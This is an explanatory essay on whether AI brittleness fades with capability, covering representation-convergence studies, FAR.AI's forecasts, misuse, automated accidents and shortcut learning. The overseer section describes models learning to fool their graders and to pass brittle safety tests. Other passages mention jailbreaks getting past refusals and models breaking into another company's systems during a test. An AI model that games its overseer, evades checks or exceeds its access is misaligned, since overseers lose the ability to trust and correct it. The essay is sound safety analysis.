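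Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret. Suppose one bet would win 75% of the time and the alternative 25%. An agent that picks the worse bet 3% of the time loses, on average, 2% of the wins it could have had. To keep its loss on such bets to 2% or less, it must therefore nearly always be able to tell situations that favor one bet from those that favor the other. But Nayebi stresses that a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

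### Why the theorems do not make capable systems robust

Each of these theorems assumes an agent that already succeeds across many shifts or goals and proves that it has a world model. To show that capability brings robustness, someone would instead have to argue that capability in some domains leads to an accurate world model and that such a model leads to robust behavior, and the theorems support neither step.

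Capability in a domain requires the knowledge that tasks in that domain depend on. An agent that could break into almost any computer network, including ones whose owners had changed their defenses, would need a good model of networks, but it could still know very little about how hospital staff behave in a power cut. A system might therefore satisfy a regret bound only for the shifts that a harmful task involves. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge, so the theorem does not rule out a system that is both dangerous and brittle. Its brittleness would protect people only if the task took it outside the conditions it could handle, or if somebody could force it outside them.

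Being able to do many tasks is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until something interferes with one of them. A system could therefore pass a very wide range of tests under normal conditions and still lack the knowledge it would need if those conditions changed.

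More training won't necessarily supply that knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one. Better methods or larger models could extract more from the same data, but if two causal models fit the data equally well, the agent can't tell from the data which one is right. It would need further assumptions or data from interventions.

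An accurate world model doesn't guarantee robust behavior either, because a system also has to use the model well. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned how its environment works but still fail because of planning errors. Their theorem shows only that an observer could extract information about the environment from the agent's choices. Go programs are an extreme case, since they plan with the exact rules of the game and still lose to simple tricks.

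The theorems give some support to the view that brittleness will go away. If companies train agents that cope with a very wide range of changes, those agents will know a great deal about how the world works, and that knowledge could help them with tasks they weren't trained on. How much it helps in practice depends on what real systems learn.

### Shared concepts and shared representations

Real systems might converge even where no theorem guarantees it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a reason, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The exact positions of the molecules in a cylinder of gas make almost no difference to anything across the room, so the gas's temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict its effects there. In general, a short summary f(X) of a system's full state X is enough to predict something far away, Y, when P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)).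 Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world allows such summaries, that ordinary human concepts like "tree" correspond to them, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

If this is correct, a capable system should come to classify things by features that matter widely rather than by accidents of its training data, which would make it more robust. But the summaries work for typical arrangements of the details. Someone who could place every molecule in a gas could make it briefly behave in a way that could not be predicted from its temperature and pressure. An attacker who chooses the details of an input has similar control, so even a system with the right concepts might misapply them to inputs designed to mislead it.

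In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related claim about existing neural networks. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. The hypothesis is that as networks become larger and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. One proposed cause is that each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for all the tasks.

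The numbers themselves can't be compared directly, because two networks may arrange them in completely different ways. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For images and text, they use pictures from Wikipedia with their captions:

1. A vision model processes the pictures, and a language model processes the captions.
2. For each picture, the researchers find the k other pictures whose representations are closest to it, for instance the closest ten.
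3. They do the same for its caption among the other captions.
4. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. If a picture of a harbor and its caption share three of their ten neighbors, that pair contributes 0.3.

By this measure, better language models were more similar to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard set also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues sum up the pattern as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". If the same held for failures, brittleness would fade with capability. One limit the researchers acknowledge is that different sources of information may capture different things. Touch, for example, reveals an object's shape but not its color.

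### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models get higher similarity scores by chance. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, which raises some similarity measures even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models. Comparing more pairs raises the best score by chance.

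To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each caption went with a random picture. They repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity with model size. For shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. That measure was less vulnerable from the start, because with 1,024 items and ten neighbors each, unrelated models of any size share only about 1% of neighbors by chance.

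Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. The models did not agree on distances, even between neighbors.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues disputed that reading. They argue that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure depended only on which items were related, while the overall measures also depended on how strongly they were related. They therefore built an overall measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted how many of the 1,023 links two models had in common. More capable models shared more links even after the correction for size, and across the 204 pairs this score rose and fell almost exactly with the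 neighbor score.

The close match partly follows from how the new measure is defined. The shortest connecting network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. So the new measure depends more on local similarity than the word "global" suggests, although it also depends on links that join distant groups.

You et al. agree with the earlier paper that distances converge much less. When they made the test so strict that a 1% disagreement about a link's length removed most of the credit for that link, less than 6% of the original score remained for both local and global links. A test this strict was bound to lower the score, but the tendency of more capable models to resemble each other also weakened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the rival hypotheses partly to researchers using measures of different strength under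 different settings.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the original trend does not extend to recent language models, whose similarity to vision models levels off as their reasoning scores improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative enough, though vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that captions can also distort the similarity scores, because language models differ in how consistently they represent different descriptions of one scene. The evidence for some shared structure is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that capable models are approaching one complete and accurate picture of the world.

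### Ordinary inputs and rare ones

Even perfect agreement between two systems on ordinary inputs would reveal little about whether they agree on rare ones. Suppose one computer program returns whatever number it receives, and another returns the number without any minus sign. Testing them only on positive numbers would never show that they differ on every negative number. Two neural networks can likewise agree on Wikipedia's pictures and behave differently in situations those pictures don't show. Even if a test includes a few unusual inputs, differences on them will barely change the average score.

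Similarity scores are also a poor measure of whether models agree on fine distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that vision and language models agree about broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less about which members of a category are most alike. Their agreement also drops as the researchers add more items. Among a thousand pictures, a dog's nearest neighbors may be the other dogs, but among a million, the models have to agree about which dogs look most alike. Many failures depend on distinctions at least that fine, such as whether a slightly altered road sign still means "stop". An attacker who looks for the smallest change that will alter a system's answer also exploits distances, which models agree about least.

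Two systems could also represent a scene in nearly the same way and still respond differently. The usual score measures the best match between any two layers, but a network's answer depends partly on how its later layers use that information.

Finally, models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models does not establish what their representations are about, or that the models are converging on reality. The models may only have developed similar useful structures from large datasets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked a related question about minds, which is what makes an internal state represent dogs rather than dogs or badly lit horses, if a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog. A similarity score can't answer this, because two networks that both mistook badly lit horses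 for dogs could look almost perfectly aligned.

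## The view that a brittle system can still cause catastrophe

AI systems might stay brittle however capable they become, and their brittleness might do little to prevent a catastrophe. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a similar argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers, who had helped find the flaw in KataGo, doubted the common assumption that AI would become hard to attack as it became more capable. They thought worst-case robustness might keep lagging behind average performance, so AI could transform the economy and still be easy for an opponent to exploit.

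### FAR.AI's forecast

In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Researchers had been trying to protect image classifiers for nearly a decade, with discouraging results. One of the best defenses could guarantee a right answer for 78% of images if an attacker made only extremely small changes. For changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see, the figure fell to 55%, below the 62% of unaltered images that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, got right.

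The defense also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. It classified 84% of them correctly, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax". A company that competes on average scores has little reason to accept it until attacks start costing money.

FAR.AI's forecast uses a modest definition of success. Robustness counts as solved if nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An opponent might still trick a system into handing over 10% more in every trade, or even divert most of its resources for a while, provided that the damage isn't permanent and the opponent eventually runs out of tricks. The researchers gave these probabilities for when AI would meet that standard, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society about as much as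 the Industrial Revolution did:

| Robustness solved | Probability | Main reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A breakthrough, or steady progress alongside capability |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money for defense, and AI that helps with the research |
| Never | 35% | Attacks improve as fast as defenses |

These were subjective guesses from March 2023. Together they imply an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive while opponents can still exploit it.

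FAR.AI supports the middle case with the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and an American standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 still appears to be secure. The analogy is imperfect because cryptographers can specify exactly what a cipher must prevent, while nobody has a list of everything that would count as fooling a system that negotiates, writes software and runs machinery. For the "never" case, FAR.AI points to humans, who evolved among people trying to manipulate them and still sometimes lose everything they own to a cult.

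FAR.AI also considered the possibility that AI systems are exploitable mainly because they are incompetent. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that require careful counting. On this view, current systems only imitate intelligence, transformative AI is decades away, and many of the weaknesses will disappear by the time it arrives. The researchers found this plausible but were deeply uncertain. AI's later results in mathematics are evidence against the decades-long timeline, but not against the idea that real competence would bring robustness.

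### Whether uneven ability protects people

Today's AI is jagged, meaning that its ability varies greatly between tasks that people find similarly hard. Some people who worry about AI risk find this reassuring, because they think an AI system would need many different abilities to cause a catastrophe, and a serious weakness in any of them would stop it. Others think that one superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, might be enough, in which case a jagged system could become dangerous while still failing at simple things.

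Suppose that five abilities matter and that each becomes dangerous at a score of 100. An even system scores 90 on all five. A jagged system scores 50, 70, 90, 110 and 130, which also averages 90. If a catastrophe takes all five abilities, the jagged system is much further from causing one, because its lowest score is 50 points short and the even system's scores are only 10 short. If any one ability is enough, the jagged system is already dangerous and the even one is not. In general, the danger depends on the lowest score when every ability is needed and on the highest when one is enough, so the average can't show which system is more dangerous.

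Nobody has a reliable list of the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, so people could underestimate or overestimate the risk. They may feel safe because AI is bad at something they consider essential, when a catastrophe could happen without it. Or AI may be very bad at something that is essential but that nobody has thought to measure, in which case jaggedness is protecting people without their knowledge.

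A system that is strong at programming and AI research but brittle elsewhere deserves special concern, because it could help to repair its own weaknesses or build a successor without them. Weaknesses that protect people today might then disappear quickly.

People, ordinary software and other AI systems can make up for what a brittle system lacks, but both sides of this dispute tend to imagine a system that has to do everything itself.

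### A person supplies the missing judgment

The simplest way for a brittle system to cause great harm is to help someone who wants to cause it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful project to climbing a ladder toward a gate, the point at which a particular person or organization becomes able to cause a particular harm. Expertise, money, materials and staff are rungs that the person or organization may already have, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The same model might enable a well-equipped laboratory to cause the harm while leaving a beginner far short of being able to.

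The system can be unreliable even at the part it contributes, if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to detect. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used AI to generate thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, and 16 worked. The AI was useful despite a failure rate of about 95% because the researchers could identify the working designs by testing them. It would have been useless for a task in which every attempt had to succeed. CSIS stresses the human contribution, including expert knowledge, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. It doubts that a malicious beginner could soon manufacture a biological weapon with help from such AI.

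Experiments with non-experts suggest the same. In one study, people using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure as people with only the internet. If 10% would have succeeded without the model, about 34% would have succeeded with it. But in a trial where 153 people did the laboratory work themselves, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed it. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. Still, the results suggest that AI had made planning easier while the laboratory work remained an obstacle.

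Brittleness therefore protects people better against beginners than against experts. A beginner who receives a confident but wrong instruction may not notice until the project fails. An expert may spot the error at once, and a well-funded organization can afford to test many answers.

Brittleness can also make misuse easier. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusing is a learned behavior and, like any other, can fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the refusals are more brittle than the dangerous ability, someone who gets past them can use all of the model's abilities. FAR.AI cites an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which a language model remained exploitable even after extensive training against attacks.

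CSIS regards hacking as the area where AI needs the least human help, because the work happens on computers and the AI can often check whether a step succeeded. OpenAI's models have already broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that went wrong. The evidence for misuse in biology so far concerns plans and harmless viruses, and an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties is still a projection.

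### Automated systems act on conditions they were not built for

An automated system with enough authority can cause harm even if neither the system nor a user has hostile intent. It only has to work well enough for long enough that people let it act quickly and stop checking it. When conditions change, it keeps acting at the same speed.

Such changes are hard to prepare for. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the stop sign as an example. A car should obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one printed on a T-shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them. The paper adds that matching human robustness wouldn't be enough for a system in charge of something important, because even groups of humans handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly.

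#### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, when the US stock market was already under strain, a large trader used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of a stock index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators found that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

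This rule is reasonable in a calm market, where high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large sale won't move the price much. But volume also rises when frightened traders rush to sell, or when fast trading programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If panic then triples the volume, the program tries to sell 2,700, which adds to the panic. The program treated volume as a sign that buyers were present, and that sign became unreliable when a large seller most needed to slow down.

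The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. According to the regulators' report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. Some securities traded for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Hendrycks and colleagues put the temporary loss at a trillion dollars and attribute it to a feedback loop among automated systems that overreacted to unusual conditions.

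The crash shows that a system can do enormous damage without being generally capable. The damage came from the selling program's speed, the money it controlled and the other programs reacting to it. The program followed a fixed rule and didn't learn from data, so the crash isn't evidence about how modern AI behaves.

#### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also proposed which unit should strike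 a target and with what weapons.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled it a military target.

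At least some analysts had noticed the changes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's investigation, in which officials said the information never reached the main targeting database. They also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the failure partly to computer systems that didn't exchange information, so an analyst's note went unseen.

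AI's share of the blame is in dispute. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who blamed the people responsible for the target list and believed the compound had been on it long before the war. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had put in its database years earlier. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

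Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software that compared old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Other evidence on how well Maven identifies objects is mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But those figures are old, and Minab was a fixed site that already had a label, so they are weak evidence about this strike.

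If the press accounts are right, the brittleness was in the targeting process as a whole, because a wrong label in an old database could lead to a missile strike without anyone challenging it. The record had not been updated after the site changed. A program that worked perfectly could still have recommended the school, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed.

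Speed makes such errors more common and leaves less time to catch them. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If one record in a thousand were dangerously out of date, a military striking at that pace would hit about 13 wrong targets in a month. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. It also happens without AI, as in 1988, when an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

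#### Larger accidents

Neither the Flash Crash nor Minab was a global catastrophe. For a similar accident to become one, the automated system would have to control something much more destructive, or provoke a reaction from people who did. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine an American missile defense system that mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack, and order a retaliatory strike. The scenario draws on a real false alarm, in which a computer error nearly led to nuclear war before a man intervened.

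That man had time to doubt the computer, but Arnold and Toner expect the worst accidents where systems act too quickly for anyone to intervene, or where people have come to trust them after years of good performance. Greater capability can increase the danger even if it reduces errors, because people stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

### A model learns to exploit its overseer

AI companies can't have humans judge everything a model does in training, so they use other AI systems, called overseers, to grade it. Typically, people rate a sample of answers, developers train an overseer to predict those ratings, and then they train the main model to produce answers that the overseer scores highly.

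The main model has to be good at getting high scores, but the harm comes from the overseer's brittleness. FAR.AI points out that the two systems are opponents even if neither has a hostile aim, because training favors whatever raises the score, and fooling the overseer raises it as effectively as doing the task well.

A highly accurate overseer may not be accurate enough. Suppose that one of the model's answers in 10,000 is terrible but gets an excellent score by mistake, and that all the others get the same ordinary score. A developer who checked random answers would almost never see the mistake. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In a standard version of this method, developers also penalize the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and if training works perfectly,

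new odds of a terrible answer = old odds × e^(d/β),

where d is its advantage in score and β is the strength of the penalty. If d/β is 10, terrible answers go from one in 10,000 to about 69% of the total. If the penalty is twice as strong, they make up only about 1.5%, but the model also learns less from the overseer's correct judgments. The overseer's average accuracy before training would be the same in both cases.

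Failures like this have already happened on a small scale. FAR.AI mentions overseers that give high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers use the penalty. It also mentions a robot that learned to fool human judges by appearing to grasp an object without touching it, so replacing the overseer with a person would not fully solve the problem. The main model does not have to be sophisticated. In the KataGo research, an opponent that began with random play needed only 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received to beat the original program, and 6% to beat a version trained to resist attack.

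FAR.AI judged several approaches by how able the main model would be to exploit the overseer and how strongly training would push it to do so. Its ratings from 2023 are also subjective:

| How the developers use the overseer | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores the main model, using what it learned from human ratings | Medium | High | High |
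| It helps humans judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| The main model imitates human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A model that imitates humans works with copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| It only tests or inspects the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning looks safer because it doesn't reward the model for surprising behavior, but FAR.AI expects it to reach only about human-level performance. Most of the approaches that could produce much stronger models are riskier.

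A company can end up selecting for models that pass a test even if the test isn't used directly in training. If a model it has spent heavily on fails, the company will probably adjust the training and test again. Suppose the test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the company tests ten versions that are all still dangerous, and the results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

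More has to go wrong before these failures cause a catastrophe. A model that learned to please its overseer might only be bad at its job, and users would complain. The danger is greater if the model learned to hide problems from people in general, or acquired a harmful goal that the overseer couldn't detect, and then received real authority. It would have passed its tests because the systems checking it were brittle, even though it was quite robust itself. FAR.AI notes that developers can often correct the overseer during training, as long as humans recognize the trick in time. Recognizing it becomes harder as models take on work that humans can't evaluate.

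### Many copies share one flaw

A company can run the same AI model in thousands of places at once. Each copy may be more reliable than the person it replaces, but all the copies have the same weaknesses. A single flaw can therefore cause accidents everywhere at the same time, rather than the scattered accidents that inconsistent behavior may cause.

Two fleets of 10,000 self-driving cars can have the same average number of serious failures even if one fleet's failures are spread out and the other's all happen together. In the first fleet, each car has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, so about one car fails per day. In the second, every car has a flaw that causes a failure only under some condition that affects the whole fleet, and that condition has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring each day. All 10,000 cars therefore fail at once, about once every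 27 years.

Emergency services could cope with one crash a day, but not with 10,000 at once. The second fleet would also look safer for a long time, since it would have a 69% chance of going ten years without a failure. Companies and regulators who relied on its record would have no reason to limit it, and might well choose it over the first.

Arnold and Toner imagine a company that trains its driverless taxis to brake when they recognize a human face near the windshield. The feature works in tests, and the company installs it in every taxi. Several cities then put a singer's face on the sides of their buses, and taxis across the country brake suddenly beside the buses, causing thousands of collisions. In another of their stories, the harm builds up slowly. Millions of people use an app to check their skin for cancer, but its makers trained it mainly on people from northern Europe, so it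 misses cancers on dark skin. Researchers notice only years later, after hundreds of deaths.

These stories are fictional, though several details come from real incidents. The principle is familiar from computer security, where attackers favor widely used software because one flaw gives them access to many machines. There is less evidence about how large a simultaneous failure of AI systems could become.

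Copies of a system don't always fail together, because they work in different places and a flaw that depends on a local condition may affect only a few at a time. A company that finds the flaw early can repair every copy at once, which is much easier than retraining thousands of people. This advantage disappears if the failure spreads faster than anyone can respond, or if old versions stay in use. Arnold and Toner noted that airlines and stock exchanges still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

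Using models from several companies would help only to the extent that their flaws differ. Without any adjustment, the attack on KataGo won about 3% of games against two other Go programs. A human on FAR.AI's team could often beat one of them after adapting the strategy over a few games. If capable models converge on similar internal representations, they may share more of their mistakes. Convergence would then make individual systems more accurate on ordinary inputs, but also make different systems more likely to fail at the same time.

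### Capable but exploitable systems attack one another

Two AI systems could each be good at finding the other's flaws and bad at repairing their own. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. So in a world full of highly capable systems, nearly all of them could still be open to attack.

A brittle AI system could be dangerous even if it had good intentions. FAR.AI imagines a powerful system that truly has people's interests at heart. Hostile governments, or an AI system with harmful goals, would have strong reasons to trick it into acting against those interests. The researchers thought such a system might be fairly safe if it could improve itself enough to remove its own weaknesses, but that even a superintelligence might never be able to do so completely.

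They project three ways the contest might develop. Systems might exploit one another constantly, in near chaos. Systems might instead hold back because each feared retaliation, like states with nuclear weapons. Or they might reach an agreement, perhaps by changing their own programming so that they could not attack anyone else who had signed. Human governments cannot make such a strong promise, but each system would need to verify that the others had made the change.

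Deterrence among AI systems would probably be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and radar or satellites can usually show where a missile came from. Many more groups can carry out a cyberattack, and it is hard to prove who did it. Brittleness adds another problem, because deterrence depends on the victim being able to strike back. If one attack could disable an opponent, each side would have a reason to attack first.

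A single AI system might also gain such a large lead that weaker ones could no longer threaten it. FAR.AI thinks this might be better than constant conflict, but it would concentrate enormous power. Countries could try to share control of the system, as in the Baruch Plan, a proposal after the Second World War to give the United Nations a monopoly on nuclear technology. Sharing control this way would be unprecedented.

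The outcome might be milder than comparisons with war suggest. FAR.AI allows that AI systems might mostly take money and resources from one another, which would be less destructive than bombing. If the attacker is brittle too, people could also exploit its weaknesses. Researchers beat KataGo because they could play against it as often as they liked. Defenders would have a similar advantage over a hostile AI system if its developers had kept a copy to study, but they would have to find a usable flaw before the system did irreversible harm.

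## Whether shortcuts disappear as models become more capable

Many of the flaws that make AI systems brittle arise in ordinary training, without an adversary. A system learns a shortcut that nobody notices until conditions change. If shortcuts disappear as models become more capable, dangerous systems will mostly be free of them. Otherwise, a model could acquire a dangerous capability while still relying on shortcuts.

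### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose developers want a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They have 500 images from an emergency hospital, all of patients with pneumonia, and 500 from a screening clinic, all of healthy people. Only the hospital's technicians put a small metal tag next to the patient before taking the picture. The rules "pneumonia if the lungs are cloudy" and "pneumonia if there is a tag" both fit all 1,000 images.

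The program adds the two clues together,

score = w₁ × tag + w₂ × cloudiness,

and predicts pneumonia if the score is above zero. The tag is bright and always looks the same, so it counts as +3 when present and −3 when absent. Cloudiness is harder to see, so it counts as only +1 or −1. Training then goes like this:

1. Both weights start at zero, so the program is guessing.
2. Each image pushes each weight toward the right answer, in proportion to the strength of the clue. The tag's weight therefore grows three times as fast.
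3. Training stops once the program is confident about every image, for instance at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. A hospital image now scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and a clinic image scores −10.

The tag contributes nine of the ten points, although the lungs alone would have been enough to classify the images correctly. The program gets every new image from the same two places right, so testing it on them doesn't reveal the problem. Then the hospital starts to X-ray patients with broken ribs and healthy lungs. Their images score 9 − 1 = 8, which in a standard model of this kind means a 99.97% probability of pneumonia. If half the hospital's new patients have healthy lungs, the program's accuracy there falls from 100% to 50%.

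Another million images from the same sources wouldn't help, since they would contain the same coincidence. A few exceptions, such as healthy patients with a tag, could help a lot. These patients score below zero only if w₂ is more than three times w₁, so a program that has to get them right must rely mainly on the lungs.

The tag example comes from a real case. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, partly from metal tokens in the images. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, so the hospital was useful for predicting pneumonia. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

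Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and argued that all had a common cause. Researchers usually test a network on examples that resemble its training data, where a shortcut works as well as the intended rule.

Which rule a model learns depends partly on chance, as well as on how easy the rule is to learn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed when conditions changed, for example on photographs of the retina from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called this underspecification, meaning that the data and training method don't fully determine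 which rule a network learns.

Since 2020, models have become much larger and have learned from far more varied data. Variety should remove shortcuts, because it supplies exceptions like the tagged patient with healthy lungs. It is less clear that size removes them. A larger network could detect fainter clues in the lungs, but nothing in training would teach it to ignore the tag as long as the tag always predicted the right answer. So shortcuts may survive wherever the training data contain no exceptions to them.

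### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's mistake to its training data because companies mostly keep that data secret. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model only on solutions to the 15 puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides the tiles until they are in order.

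A conventional program solved a million randomly chosen boards. Bhatia wrote out each solution as a line of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a final mark for "solved". The model learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do with words, so it chose moves by predicting them. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and in all but two of those it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

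Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, then lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It was also confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of over 97%.

The cause was the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. A million training boards would most likely include none of these. The test had the same gap, because 3,000 random boards have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. The model scored nearly perfectly because the test included none of the boards it was weak on.

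The training data contained a million final moves, because every solution ended with one. But those moves always came after a long list of other moves, never directly after the description of a starting board. Someone who understood the puzzle would see that a board one move from solved is the same situation in both cases. A rule that treated the two cases alike would have fitted the training data just as well, but the model had evidently learned a different one.

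Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix the problem. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a blog post from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.5, describes similar failures, including one on a sliding puzzle, and says that models trained on those tasks would certainly do them easily. Its author was worried that all the models' other training had not carried over to something so simple, and doubted that such models could do any truly novel reasoning. AI's later mathematical proofs are strong evidence against that doubt, but they don't show that every simple skill now carries over.

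Commercial models also learn from much more varied material than Bhatia's did, including many easy examples of common tasks. Their gaps must therefore be in rarer cases, and his demonstration can't show how many there are. It does show that a model can learn to solve hard cases and still fail easy ones, even within one puzzle with fixed rules.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers looked for such gaps in commercial models with a test of questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe how they chose the questions:

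1. They collected widely shared social media posts in which new models made elementary mistakes, and sorted the mistakes by the skill involved.
2. They wrote new questions that each tested a single skill.
3. They gave each question four times to each of five models available in the spring of 2026, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.
4. Reviewers confirmed that a person could answer the question without expertise and that an AI's failure on it would look absurd.

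The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

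Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved every family at least once. But they averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%. So the best models have the abilities the test requires but don't always use them.

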